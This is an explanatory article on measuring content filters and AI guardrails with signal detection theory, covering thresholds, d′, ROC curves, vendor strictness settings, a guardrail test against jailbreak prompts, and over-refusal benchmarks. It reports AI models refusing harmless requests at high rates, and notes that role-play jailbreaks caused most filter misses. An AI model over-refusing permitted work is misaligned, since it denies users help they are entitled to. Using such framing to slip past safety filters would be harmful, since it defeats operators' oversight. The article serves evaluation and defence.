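# Strictness and accuracy in content filters

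## How a content filter turns a score into a decision

A content filter decides whether to block, flag or pass a piece of content. Email providers use filters to catch spam, schools use them to block parts of the web, and social platforms use them to check uploaded images. Companies that offer AI models often use one filter to check what users send and another to check what the model writes back. Filters used this way are also called guardrails or safety classifiers.

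A filter can err by blocking harmless content or by letting harmful content through. How often it makes each error depends on how well it can tell harmful content from harmless content and how readily it blocks content. These properties are separate, but both affect the same error rates, so people easily confuse them. Much of the vocabulary for separating them comes from signal detection theory, which radar researchers and psychologists had developed by the mid-1950s to describe how an observer detects a faint signal in noise.

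### From item to action

A classifier, usually a machine learning model, first gives the item a score that is higher the more likely the item is to be harmful. The filter then acts if the score is above a threshold chosen in advance. Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix*, a lesson in the company's machine learning course, illustrates this with two emails, one scoring 0.99 for spam and the other 0.51. With the threshold at 0.5, both go to the spam folder, and with the threshold at 0.95, only the first does.

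Commercial filters usually group scores into levels. Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters*, the documentation for its Gemini filters, describes separate scores for hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit content and dangerous content. Each score runs from 0 to 1, and the filter converts it into one of four levels: negligible, low, medium or high. The customer picks the level at which blocking starts. In one sample output, a response scores 0.954 for dangerous content, which counts as high, and the filter blocks it.

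A second sample on the same page is less clear-cut. The user asks for five disrespectful things to say to the universe after stubbing a toe in the dark, and the model has instructions to be as mean as possible. The response scores 0.716 for harassment, which counts as medium. The customer has chosen to block everything rated low or above, so the user gets no answer. If the customer had chosen to block only high ratings, the same response would have gone through.

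An item is flagged when its score passes the threshold, and blocking it is one of several possible actions. Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview*, which covers a separate service for screening prompts and responses, describes an "inspect only" mode that logs a violation and lets the content continue. OpenAI advises developers to treat its scores as signals for their own policy, not as an automatic decision to block. In the example in OpenAI's *Moderation* guide, a frame from a war film is flagged for violence, with a score of 0.86, but not for graphic violence, with a score of 0.38. A film archive and a children's app could reasonably treat that frame differently.

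### The four outcomes and their rates

An item is harmful or harmless, and the filter flags it or passes it, which makes four outcomes:

| | Harmful item | Harmless item |
|---|---|---|
| Filter flags it | True positive | False positive |
| Filter passes it | False negative | True negative |

A person has to judge which of these cells a real item belongs in, because the score alone cannot determine it. Google Cloud defines harassment as abusive comments that target another individual. The blocked list of insults was aimed at the universe, which is not an individual, so the block looks like a false positive.

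The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that the filter flags. The detection rate, which machine learning texts call the true positive rate or recall, is the share of harmful items that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful. The base rate is the share of all items that are harmful, which depends on the traffic and not on the filter.

For *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?*, Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, sent 1,000 benign and 123 malicious prompts to the filters of three unnamed cloud platforms in early 2025. The input filter of "Platform 2" blocked 6 of the benign prompts and 112 of the malicious ones, so its false positive rate was 0.6% and its detection rate was 91%. Its precision was 95%, since 112 of the 118 prompts it blocked were malicious.

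### One filter at three thresholds

Suppose the scores of harmless items follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 0, and the scores of harmful items follow another with a mean of 2. Both have a standard deviation of 1. Scores on this scale can fall below 0 or rise above 1, which doesn't affect the argument. The curves overlap, so some harmless items score higher than some harmful ones, and no threshold can separate the two groups completely.

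A threshold is a vertical line through this picture. The share of the area under the harmless curve to the right of the line is the false positive rate, and the same share for the harmful curve is the detection rate. With the line at 1, the filter flags about 16% of harmless items and 84% of harmful ones. At 2, it flags 2.3% and 50%, and at 3, it flags 0.13% and 16%.

Between the first setting and the last, the false positive rate falls by a factor of more than a hundred, but every item keeps the same score. Only the filter's strictness changes, meaning how readily it flags anything, harmful or not. The threshold sets strictness, and a lower threshold makes a stricter filter. An operator who published only the drop in false positives could make this change in strictness look like a great technical advance.

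Discrimination is how well the score separates harmful from harmless items, whatever the threshold. In the picture, it is the distance between the two curves relative to their spread. Improving it requires a better classifier. If a new model moved the harmful scores from around 2 to around 3, a threshold of 2 would still flag 2.3% of harmless items, but it would catch 84% of harmful ones instead of 50%. In signal detection theory, d′ (d-prime) measures discrimination and the criterion c measures strictness.

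When psychologists use that theory, "strict" means the opposite of what it ordinarily means for a filter. In Hanover College's teaching material, for instance, a strict criterion is one that produces few false alarms. An observer with a strict criterion is slow to say "yes, there is a signal", whereas a strict filter is quick to block.

Real scores need not form bell curves. Whatever their shape, raising the threshold can only lower the two rates or leave them unchanged, because an item that doesn't reach a low threshold won't reach a higher one.

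### When harmful items are rare

The share of blocked items that are actually harmful depends on the base rate as well as the false positive rate and the detection rate. Suppose a filter checks a million items and 1 in 1,000 is harmful, so 1,000 are harmful and 999,000 are not.

| Threshold | Harmful items flagged | Harmless items flagged | Precision | Share of all decisions that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
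| 1 | 841 | about 158,500 | 0.5% | 84.1% |
| 2 | 500 | about 22,700 | 2.2% | 97.7% |
| 3 | 159 | about 1,350 | 10.5% | 99.8% |

At the middle threshold a false positive rate of 2.3% sounds low, but about 98 of every 100 flagged items are harmless. There are 999 harmless items for each harmful one, so a small slice of the first group outweighs half of the second. In general, with base rate b, detection rate D and false positive rate F,

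precision = bD / (bD + (1 − b)F).

The formula also shows how misleading a precision figure from a test set can be. In Unit 42's test, about 11% of the prompts were malicious, and Platform 2 had a precision of 95%. With the same two error rates, its precision would be about 13% on traffic where 1 prompt in 1,000 is malicious. Precision depends on the traffic as well as the filter, so a precision figure means little without the base rate.

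### Why "accuracy" is a poor word for this

In machine learning, accuracy means the number of correct predictions divided by the number of all predictions, as defined in Google's *Machine Learning Glossary*. A model with 40 right and 10 wrong is 80% accurate. The last column of the table above shows accuracy, which rises from 84.1% to 99.8% as the filter goes from catching most of the harmful items to missing most of them. A filter that flagged nothing would have an even higher accuracy of 99.9%.

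The thresholds' ranking by accuracy depends on the proportion of harmful items in the test set. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless items, the same three thresholds would score 84%, 74% and 58%, reversing their ranking. Saylor Academy's *Accuracy, Recall, Precision, and Related Metrics*, a reprint of Google's course material, therefore advises against using accuracy on imbalanced data, where one class far outnumbers the other.

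A balanced test set does not fully solve the problem. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science explains that observed accuracy depends on both how well the evidence separates two states of the world and how cautiously the decision maker responds. The University of Birmingham's *Signal Detection Theory* handout compares two methods that are each right 80% of the time. One detects 80% of the signals and raises a false alarm on 20% of the trials without a signal. The other detects 98% of the signals and raises a false alarm on 38% of the trials without one. By the handout's calculation, the second method discriminates better and also reports a signal much more readily, but neither difference shows up in the accuracy figure.

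People who ask whether a filter is accurate usually want to know about its discrimination, meaning how well its scores separate content that should be blocked from content that should be allowed. The share of correct decisions also depends on the threshold and the base rate.

### Strictness settings in commercial products

Cloud providers let customers set strictness, normally through a few named levels and not a numerical threshold. The names follow no common convention.

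| Provider and product | What the levels grade | Strictest setting | Most lenient setting that still blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud, Gemini filters | Probability of harm, or probability and severity | "Block low and above" | "Block only high" |
| AWS, Bedrock Guardrails | Confidence that the content is harmful | "High" | "Low" |
| Microsoft, Foundry (classic portal) | Severity of the harm | "Low, medium, high" | "High" |

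The AWS and Google settings do nearly the same thing under opposite names. AWS's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes a setting for the strength of the filter. At "High", the filter blocks content that it classes as harmful with high, medium or low confidence, and at "Low" it blocks only the high-confidence cases. Google's setting is the level at which blocking begins, so "low" is the strictest option. Someone who moved an application between the two providers and kept the same word would turn the strictest filter into the most lenient one, or the reverse.

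The filter described in Microsoft's *Configure content filters* removes content at the medium and high levels by default. These levels measure how severe the content is, not how sure the classifier is. Google's *Safety settings*, the guide for developers who use the Gemini API, illustrates the difference with two sentences, "The robot punched me" and "The robot slashed me up". The first might have the higher probability of being unsafe, though a reader might find the second more severe. Because the API blocks on probability, it could block the first and allow the second. On a severity scale, a stricter setting flags milder material, and whether that is an error depends on what the operator wanted to keep out.

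Microsoft's documentation is inconsistent about which end of the scale is strict. In mid-2026, its overview of guardrails for the newer Foundry portal described "Low" as flagging content at low severity and above, but called it the least restrictive setting. "High" flagged only the most severe content, but was labelled "most restrictive". These labels are reversed, since a filter that flags everything from low severity upwards flags the most. For its Windows AI features, Microsoft uses "low" for the strictest available setting.

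In *Azure AI Foundry content filtering documentation does not match content filtering UI*, a post on Microsoft's support forum, Kumar (2025) described spending four hours with support staff who were also unsure which setting would let more severe content through. The documentation indicated "high" and the interface indicated "low". Kumar tried both, and "high" blocked more. This is one customer's report from September 2025, but testing a few items of known severity is a sound way to find out whether a higher setting blocks more or less. Labels that describe the amount of blocking, such as Google's "Block few", "Block some" and "Block most", are harder to misread.

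A setting's label doesn't give its error rate, even when read correctly. Google Cloud rates the false positive risk of Model Armor's three settings as very low, moderate and high, but gives no numbers. Unit 42 set every platform in its test to the strictest level available, and the platforms' input filters blocked 0.1%, 0.6% and 13.1% of the same 1,000 benign prompts.

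## What one pair of error rates can and cannot show

Platform 1 had the lowest false positive rate of the three services in Unit 42's test. Its input filter blocked only one benign prompt, but it let through 58 of the 123 malicious ones. A low false positive rate can come from a good classifier or from a high threshold for flagging, since a filter that flags few prompts overall will flag few benign ones.

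Knowing the detection rate as well as the false positive rate settles some comparisons. Filter A is better than filter B at the settings compared if it flags no more of the harmless items, catches at least as many of the harmful ones, and does better on at least one of these counts. This holds however rare harmful content is and however serious each kind of error is. If A has both a lower false positive rate and a lower detection rate, it may just be more permissive. Its classifier could be worse than B's, equally good, or better.

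None of the three platforms beats another on both error rates. Platform 1 blocked the fewest prompts of both kinds, and Platform 3 blocked the most. Platform 2 blocked 125 fewer benign prompts than Platform 3 but also caught two fewer malicious ones. Most operators would gladly accept that tradeoff, but someone guarding against a single disastrous answer might not.

### Calculating discrimination and strictness

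Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the formulas that turn a pair of error rates into d′, for discrimination, and c, for strictness:

d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false positive rate)

c = −½ [z(detection rate) + z(false positive rate)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.023) is about −2. In Excel the function is NORMSINV.

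In the earlier example of two bell curves whose means lie 2 standard deviations apart, a threshold of 2 gives rates of 2.3% and 50%, so d′ = 0 − (−2) = 2 and c = −½ (0 − 2) = 1. Moving the threshold to 1 changes c to 0, and moving it to 3 changes c to 2, but d′ stays at 2. At all three thresholds, d′ is the distance between the means, and c is the distance of the threshold from the point where the curves cross. c is positive for a permissive filter and negative for a strict one. Some authors leave out the minus sign in the formula for c, which reverses the meaning of its sign.

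An operator whose filter misses too much needs to know whether to lower the threshold or replace the classifier. Stanislaw and Todorov mention a similar problem with factory inspectors, who often find fewer faulty items as a shift goes on. This is usually because they become less willing to call an item faulty, not because they become worse at seeing faults, and a remedy for one problem would not fix the other.

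The formulas assume that the scores of harmful and harmless items both follow bell curves and that the two curves have the same standard deviation. If either assumption fails, d′ changes with the threshold even though the classifier stays the same. A single pair of error rates cannot show whether these assumptions hold, because any pair of rates between 0 and 1 exactly fits some pair of bell curves with equal standard deviations. Stanislaw and Todorov consider the assumption of equal standard deviations particularly doubtful.

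If a filter flags none of the harmless items in a test, or all of the harmful ones, z is infinite. The log-linear correction avoids this by adding 0.5 to the number of flagged items in each group and 1 to the size of each group before calculating the rates. Its advocates recommend using it on all data, not just when a rate is 0 or 1. For Platform 1, the corrected rates are 1.5/1,001 and 65.5/124, which lower d′ from 3.2 to 3.0.

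The correction makes the highest possible d′ depend on the size of the test. A filter that makes no mistakes on 8 harmful and 20 harmless items gets a d′ of 3.6, while one that makes no mistakes on 800 harmful and 2,000 harmless items gets 6.7. When a filter makes no mistakes on a small test, its high d′ therefore reflects the number of items as much as the filter.

### Three platforms at their strictest settings

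Besides choosing the strictest settings, Unit 42 used the same underlying language model throughout, so that differences in model behavior would not affect the comparison. The 123 malicious prompts came from JailbreakBench, a public collection of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a model into answering a request it should refuse. Unit 42 picked prompts that human evaluators had judged successful. The detection rates therefore measure performance against proven attacks, and plainly worded harmful requests would probably be easier to catch.

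Unit 42 published the counts in the table below. The last three columns are calculated from those counts. Youden's J, a measure used in medical testing, is the detection rate minus the false positive rate.

| Input filter | Benign prompts blocked (of 1,000) | Jailbreaks blocked (of 123) | d′ | c | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platform 1 | 1 | 65 | 3.2 | 1.5 | 0.53 |
| Platform 2 | 6 | 112 | 3.9 | 0.6 | 0.90 |
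| Platform 3 | 131 | 114 | 2.6 | −0.2 | 0.80 |

The strictest available setting gave a c of 1.5 on Platform 1 and −0.2 on another platform, a gap of 1.7 standard deviations. Customers of Platform 1 could not close the gap because they had no stricter setting to choose.

Platform 2 has the highest d′, which suggests that its classifier separates the two kinds of prompt better. That is more valuable than a well-placed threshold, which is what Unit 42's description of the results as a sign of a "more balanced configuration" suggests. A better-placed threshold could make Platform 3 less strict, but by the equal-width calculation it could not give Platform 3 both of Platform 2's error rates.

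Unit 42's figures for Platform 1 do not quite agree. Blocking 65 of 123 jailbreaks would leave 58 misses, but a later breakdown lists only 51. Using 51 raises d′ from 3.2 to 3.3 and does not change the order of the platforms. Role-play prompts, which wrap a forbidden request in a fictional scene or persona, made up 42 of the 51 listed misses on Platform 1, 10 of 11 on Platform 2 and 7 of 9 on Platform 3.

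### The curve behind each index

In the table, the ranking of Platforms 1 and 3 depends on the measure. Platform 1 discriminates better by d′, but Platform 3 does better by Youden's J. Platform 1 has higher plain accuracy on Unit 42's mix of prompts, 95% to 88%, but Platform 3 would have higher accuracy on an evenly balanced mix, 90% to 76%.

Swets (1986) explained the source of such conflicts in *Indices of Discrimination or Diagnostic Accuracy*. On a graph of detection rate against false positive rate, the operating points that share the same value of an index form a line or curve. Anyone who uses the index to measure discrimination treats those points as equally good and assumes that a filter moves along that line when its threshold changes. The filter actually moves along its ROC curve. If that curve has a different shape from the line, the index will rise or fall with the threshold even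 though discrimination has not changed.

For Youden's J, the lines are straight with a slope of 1, so J stays constant when each extra percentage point of false positives comes with one extra point of detection. The lines for accuracy are also straight, but their slope depends on the test set. On Unit 42's mix, accuracy stays constant when each extra point of false positives comes with about eight extra points of detection.

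Straight lines would be correct if there were only three kinds of item: clearly harmful ones, clearly harmless ones, and a middle group that the filter could not tell apart. Lowering the threshold would then mean flagging more of the middle group at random. Most classifiers make finer distinctions. A National Academies text explains that in detection experiments with people, the measured curve is bowed, whereas a simple threshold model predicts a straight line.

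Swets compared the indices with curves from studies of perception, memory, weather forecasting, lie detection, information retrieval and medical diagnosis. With both rates expressed as z-values, these curves are nearly straight lines. Most of their slopes lie between 0.7 and 1.0, but some are as low as about 0.5 or as high as about 1.5. The slope is the standard deviation of the harmless scores divided by that of the harmful scores. Because d′ assumes a slope of exactly 1, it usually fits these curves better than accuracy or Youden's J, but it can still be misleading. Along one of Swets's example curves, d′ falls from about 2.7 to about 1.3 when only the threshold changes.

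This is enough to explain the disagreement over Platforms 1 and 3. In z-values, Platform 1 lies at −3.09 for false positives and 0.07 for detection, and Platform 3 at −1.12 and 1.45. The line between them has a slope of 1.38/1.97, or about 0.70, which is within the usual range. That slope would mean that the scores of jailbreaks vary about 1.4 times as widely as those of benign prompts, which is plausible because some of the attacks were blunt and others well disguised. The two filters could therefore have equally good classifiers and differ only in their thresholds. Unit 42's data can't settle whether they do, even though d′ is 3.2 for Platform 1 and 2.6 for Platform 3.

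The same two measured rates lead to very different predictions depending on the assumed shape of the curve. Suppose Platform 1 lowered its threshold until it blocked 13.1% of benign prompts, as Platform 3 does. If Youden's J stayed constant, Platform 1 would then catch 66% of the jailbreaks. If d′ stayed constant, it would catch 98%. If its rates followed the line with a slope of 0.70, it would catch 93%, the same as Platform 3.

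Platform 2 does not fit on that line. At its false positive rate of 0.6%, z is −2.51, so the line predicts a detection z-value of 0.07 + 0.70 × (3.09 − 2.51), or about 0.48. This is a detection rate of 68%, but Platform 2 caught 91%. A line from Platform 2 to Platform 1 would need a slope of about 2.2, and one to Platform 3 about 0.08, both far outside the range that Swets reported. Platform 2 also comes first by d′, Youden's J and accuracy on either mix of prompts, so its lead does not depend on one choice of index. However, Platform 1's position on the graph is uncertain because it rests on a single blocked benign prompt.

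Some newer tests use an index on which a filter can't do well by blocking everything or nothing. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools, on 263 pairs of tasks. In each pair, the agent should carry out one task and decline or ask about the other, which differs in a single controlled detail. An agent gets credit only if it handles both correctly, so one that always acts or always declines scores zero, and one that chooses at random should average at most 25%. The index still depends on strictness, however. For the bell curves with a d′ of 2, if the scores within each pair were independent, a filter would get 71% of pairs right with the threshold at 1 and 49% with the threshold at 2.

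### When the harmless items are easy

In Unit 42's test, the output filters, which checked what the model wrote, had almost no false positives. Platforms 1 and 3 blocked no harmless responses to the 1,000 benign prompts. Platform 2 blocked two by the main count, though Unit 42's closer review found that neither was a clear mistake. On this evidence, the output filters look much better than the input filters.

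The output filters had an easier job because they checked responses already shaped by alignment, the training that developers use to make language models refuse harmful requests. Given benign prompts, the model either gave ordinary help or declined. It wrote nothing resembling forbidden content, so the filters had little to flag by mistake.

The output filters also had few harmful responses to catch. When Unit 42 turned off the input filters and sent the 123 jailbreaks, the model refused 109 of them, leaving 14 harmful responses. The output filters on Platforms 1, 2 and 3 blocked 9, 13 and 8 of those and missed 5, 1 and 6. Platform 3's filter thus had a false positive rate of zero and a detection rate of 57%. An earlier table in Unit 42's write-up gives only 2, 1 and 0 output blocks, but the higher figures fit the 109 refusals, since blocks and misses add up to 14 on every platform.

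A low false positive rate can therefore reflect an easy set of harmless items, as well as good discrimination or a high threshold. Calculating d′ does not rule out easy items, because d′ measures how well a filter discriminates on a particular set of items. If the harmless items in a test look nothing like the harmful ones, their scores lie far from the harmful scores, and d′ is high. Replacing them with harder items lowers d′, even though the filter has not changed.

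Unit 42's benign prompts came from four collections covering photography descriptions, general knowledge, mathematics and Python code, plus some harmless prompts with words such as "kill" or "drugs". The input filters on Platforms 1 and 2 produced seven false positives between them, all requests to review code. Without code in the test, both filters would have had a false positive rate of zero. Of Platform 3's 131 false positives, 95 were mathematics questions, 25 were code reviews, 6 were general knowledge questions and 5 concerned images. Platform 3's false positive rate on another service's traffic would therefore depend heavily on how many users asked mathematics questions.

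Researchers who study refusals by language models face the same difficulty. A model that refuses some requests works as its own filter. Refusing a harmful request is a detection, and refusing a harmless one is a false positive, often called over-refusal. In *OR-Bench*, Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) noted that randomly chosen everyday prompts produce very few refusals. To find more, they had a language model write harmful prompts and rewrite each one into several harmless prompts that sounded risky. Three other models then voted on whether the rewritten prompts were safe. This produced 80,000 prompts, such as a question about legitimate ways to keep assets from being discovered.

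A model's apparent false positive rate can depend heavily on the test set. Meta's Llama-3-70b answered nearly all of the 250 harmless prompts in XSTest, an older handwritten collection, but refused 37.7% of the roughly 1,000 prompts in OR-Bench's hard subset. The hard subset overstates the problem, however, because Cui and colleagues chose prompts that at least three large or recent models had refused. They acknowledge that this selection amplifies the rates. Neither figure measures how often an ordinary user would meet a mistaken refusal.

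### Models that refuse more of everything

Cui and colleagues tested 32 models on the hard subset and on about 600 harmful prompts. Models that refused more of the harmful prompts also tended to refuse more of the harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89, where 1 would mean that the models ranked in the same order on both rates. Six of the models, from 2023 and 2024, illustrate what can produce such a correlation. Their values of d′ and c are calculated from the published rates.

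| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts refused | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo-0301 | 57.4% | 94.7% | 1.4 | −0.9 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo-0613 | 38.4% | 92.1% | 1.7 | −0.6 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo-0125 | 12.7% | 62.1% | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| GPT-4-turbo-2024-04-09 | 12.7% | 96.5% | 3.0 | −0.3 |
| Claude-3-opus | 91.0% | 98.1% | 0.7 | −1.7 |
| Claude-3.5-Sonnet | 43.8% | 97.0% | 2.0 | −0.9 |

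Between the first and last of these releases of OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, the share of harmless prompts refused fell from more than half to about an eighth, but the share of harmful prompts refused also fell, from 94.7% to 62.1%. d′ ended where it had started, so almost the whole change was in strictness. Between Anthropic's Claude-3-opus and Claude-3.5-Sonnet, the rate of mistaken refusals fell by more than half, while the share of harmful prompts refused fell by only about one percentage point, so d′ rose sharply. Cui and colleagues took the general decline in over-refusal among newer models as progress in safety alignment. The Claude figures support that reading, but the GPT-3.5 figures do not, and Cui and colleagues also point out that the later GPT-3.5 release was less safe.

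The correlation is good evidence that these 32 models differed widely in strictness and that their rates of mistaken refusal largely reflected this. It is not evidence that they were equally good at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones. GPT-3.5-turbo-0125 and GPT-4-turbo both refused 12.7% of harmless prompts, but GPT-3.5-turbo-0125 refused 62.1% of harmful prompts, while GPT-4-turbo refused 96.5%. The correlation can be high despite differences this large if strictness varies even more. A comparison between finished models also cannot prove that reducing mistaken refusals in any one of them must make it less safe.

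The pattern also depends on which models and prompts a study includes. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), an audit of 21 models, found practically no correlation between refusing harmless requests and complying with harmful ones (r = −0.032). If the models differed mainly in strictness, those that refused more harmless requests should have complied with fewer harmful ones. Rates of mistaken refusal ranged from 0.26% to 40.7%, but several models had almost no harmful compliance, and a correlation is harder to detect when many models are near the limit on one measure. Even so, the result rules out treating OR-Bench's correlation of 0.89 as a general law.

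### Changing the instructions and keeping the model

Changing one thing about a model gives better evidence of cause than comparing different models. The system prompt, which holds the developer's instructions to the model and comes before anything the user writes, is easy to change. When Cui and colleagues used it to tell four models to be both helpful and safe, all four refused more harmful prompts and more harmless ones. GPT-3.5-turbo-0125 refused about 35 percentage points more of the harmful prompts and 55 points more of the harmless ones, so its d′ stayed at about 1.4. Mistral-large did better, refusing about 20 points more of the harmful prompts and about 10 points more of the harmless ones. That raised its d′ from 1.9 to 2.3, though rounding makes both estimates approximate.

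In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) studied this with 13 models. They wrote 72 system prompts in eight families, such as "Answer" prompts, which asked for direct help, and "Refuse" prompts, which put safety first. Each family had three levels of clarity. Vague prompts only named a priority, explicit prompts gave conditions for applying it, and the clearest prompts added what to do in uncertain cases. Ten open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, received the same 600 unsafe and 250 safe requests under each prompt. Gupta and Tanwisuth counted refusals and calculated d′ and c with the log-linear correction.

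Prompt family affected strictness much more than discrimination, with a partial eta squared of 0.286 for c and 0.080 for d′. This statistic compares the variation a factor explains with the variation left unexplained, and higher values mean a larger effect. Average c was 0.553 with Answer prompts and 0.302 with Refuse prompts, and it was lower with Refuse prompts for all 13 models. For a filter with a d′ of 2.4, that drop in c would raise the detection rate from about 74% to 82% and the false positive rate from about 4% to 7%. The differences in d′ between prompt families were small, and their direction varied from model to model. Answer prompts had the highest reported average d′, at 2.46, compared with 2.25 for prompts that told the model to rely on evidence.

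Clearer instructions also made models more likely to refuse. Average c fell from 0.506 with vague prompts to 0.435 with explicit ones and 0.363 with explicit ones that covered uncertain cases. d′ was 2.36, 2.35 and 2.41 respectively, with no significant difference. The choice of model had a far larger effect on d′ (partial eta squared = 0.914). A developer who wants fewer errors of both kinds would therefore have more reason to try another model than to reword the prompt.

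Because of cost, the study tested the three frontier models, GPT-6-Astra, Claude-Opus-5.5 and Gemini-3.1-Pro, on only 28 to 30 requests each, so their d′ values, between 2.88 and 4.08, are not comparable with those of the other ten. The main contrast, between the effects of prompt family on c and on d′, does not depend on these three models. With the ten fully tested models alone, the effect was 0.360 for c and 0.063 for d′. With all 13 models on the same 28 requests, it was 0.215 for c and 0.060 for d′.

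The labels are a weaker point. Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model that was also one of the models under test, classified each response as a refusal or not. A human rater who checked 105 responses from the frontier models agreed with the final labels on 72 of them. The analysis also counts clarifying questions and offers of safer help as non-refusals, so a model that answered a dangerous request with a harmless alternative would count as having missed it. Finally, d′ and c again assume equally wide bell curves. If their real widths differ, a change in strictness alone would also change d′, so the small effects on d′ could be partly artificial.

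*FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) reports a similar result from a very different intervention, which steered a model's internal activity towards fear and threat to try to make it more cautious when judging from images whether buildings were unsafe. The criterion c fell from 1.35 to −0.16, and d′ fell from 1.52 to 1.03. Those values correspond to a rise in the detection rate from about 28% to 75% and in the false positive rate from about 2% to 36%. Reporting only the detection rate would have made the model look much better, although it had become worse at telling safe buildings from unsafe ones.

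Some settings that resemble a threshold do not behave like one. A language model's temperature, for example, controls how random its word choices are. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) tested whether changing the temperature would shift the criterion and leave discrimination the same, and found that it did not act as a pure criterion shift. An operator who adjusts such a setting needs to measure both error rates again, because the earlier d′ may no longer apply.

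## ROC curves and comparison at matched error rates

Testing a filter at one threshold gives one operating point on its ROC curve, so any claim about other thresholds depends on an assumed curve. A tester who has the filter's scores for a set of labelled items can draw the real curve.

### Drawing a curve from ten messages

Suppose filter A scores ten messages, five harmful and five harmless. The table lists them from highest to lowest score. Each row gives the two rates when the threshold is just below that message's score, so the filter flags that message and every one above it.

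| Score | Message | False positive rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | harmful | 0% | 20% |
| 0.90 | harmful | 0% | 40% |
| 0.80 | harmless | 20% | 40% |
| 0.70 | harmful | 20% | 60% |
| 0.60 | harmful | 20% | 80% |
| 0.50 | harmless | 40% | 80% |
| 0.40 | harmless | 60% | 80% |
| 0.30 | harmful | 60% | 100% |
| 0.20 | harmless | 80% | 100% |
| 0.10 | harmless | 100% | 100% |

The ROC curve plots these pairs with the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and the detection rate on the vertical. It starts at the bottom left, where the filter flags nothing. Each harmful message flagged moves the curve up by a fifth, and each harmless one moves it right by a fifth, until it reaches the top right, where the filter flags everything. A perfect filter's curve would climb straight to the top before moving right. Random scores would give a curve close to the diagonal.

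A ROC curve depends only on how the scores order the messages. Multiplying every score by 100, or squaring it, leaves the curve unchanged, so testers can compare filters whose scores run on different scales. Provost and Fawcett, in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, point out that messages with the same score cross the threshold together, so they should form one diagonal step. Adding them one at a time would make the curve look better or worse depending on the order in which they were listed. A filter that returns only "low", "medium" or "high" has many ties, so its curve has few corners.

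AUROC is the area under this curve. Each of the five harmless messages adds a column 0.2 wide, and the column's height is the detection rate at that point. The heights are 0.4, 0.8, 0.8, 1 and 1, so the area is 0.80.

Counting pairs gives the same number. Five harmful and five harmless messages make 25 pairs, and the harmful message has the higher score in 20 of them. The other five pairs come from the harmless message at 0.80, which outscores three harmful ones, and those at 0.50 and 0.40, which each outscore one. AUROC is the chance that a random harmful item scores above a random harmless one, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. For the two bell curves with a d′ of 2, AUROC is 0.92 regardless of the threshold.

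### Matching one of the two rates

A matched comparison sets one error rate to the same value for every filter and compares the filters on the other. An operator with a maximum false positive rate would compare detection rates at that maximum. An operator who has to catch a certain share of harmful items would compare the filters' false positive rates when each catches that share.

Suppose filter B ranks the same ten messages differently, with one harmless message at the top, then all five harmful ones, then the other four harmless ones. At a false positive rate of 20%, filter B catches all the harmful messages and filter A catches 80% of them. Filter A needs a false positive rate of 60% to catch them all.

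Some large apparent differences between filters disappeared at matched error rates in the spam track of the 2005 Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a series of shared tests for search and filtering software. *The TREC 2005 Spam Filter Evaluation Track* (Cormack, 2006) describes tests of 53 filters on 318,482 emails. For each email, a filter had to return both a decision and a "spamminess" score, and was then told the correct answer, as if by a diligent user. The organisers could therefore measure each filter at the threshold its developers had chosen and at any other.

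The results below come from the tables for the full set of filters in Cormack and Lynam's *TREC 2005 Spam Track Overview*. They are for the public collection, which combined 39,399 legitimate emails from the energy company Enron with 52,790 spam messages.

| Filter | Legitimate mail blocked, own threshold | Spam missed, own threshold | Spam missed with 0.1% of legitimate mail blocked | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
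| bogofilter | 0.01% | 10.47% | 3.41% | 0.99952 |
| ijsSPAM2 | 0.23% | 0.95% | 1.78% | 0.99981 |
| crmSPAM3 | 2.56% | 0.15% | 2.63% | 0.99958 |
| popfile | 0.92% | 1.26% | 7.35% | 0.99675 |
| dspam-toe | 1.04% | 0.99% | 88.76% | 0.99227 |

At its own threshold, crmSPAM3 blocked about 250 times as large a share of legitimate mail as bogofilter. When both were set to block 0.1% of legitimate mail, crmSPAM3 missed slightly less spam. Its classifier was therefore at least as good as bogofilter's at that rate, and its high false positive rate came from a strict threshold. Across the track, Cormack observed that ranking the filters by blocked legitimate mail gave nearly the opposite order to ranking them by missed spam, and attributed this to their threshold settings.

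The last two rows illustrate the opposite mistake. At their own thresholds, popfile and dspam-toe had almost the same pair of error rates, so any index calculated from those rates would give them similar scores. But if both had been set to block no more than 0.1% of legitimate mail, popfile would have missed 7% of spam and dspam-toe 89%.

### When curves cross

Which filter is better can depend on the false positive rate at which they are compared. Filter B catches more harmful messages than filter A at a false positive rate of 20%, but at a rate of zero, filter A catches 40% of them and filter B catches none. Their ROC curves cross, and both have an AUROC of 0.80.

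Two of the best filters in the spam track had ROC curves that crossed on the combined collections. The curve for ijsSPAM2 was higher over most of its length, but at a false positive rate of 0.1% crmSPAM2 missed less spam (3.46%, against 3.78% for ijsSPAM2). Cormack and Lynam note that this difference was not statistically significant. They also saw reasons to choose a filter on either basis, since the result at 0.1% may reflect usefulness in practice and a curve that stays high throughout may indicate good filtering in general. The developers of crmSPAM2 traced the weaker part of its curve to a bug.

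Provost and Fawcett developed a method for comparing filters whose ROC curves cross. It plots the operating points of all the filters on one graph and finds the upper edge of their convex hull, which is the path a string would follow if stretched over the top of the points from the bottom left corner to the top right. Whatever the base rate and the relative weight given to false positives and false negatives, the best setting lies on this edge. A filter whose curve never touches the edge can therefore be discarded, even if its curve is the highest at some false positive rates.

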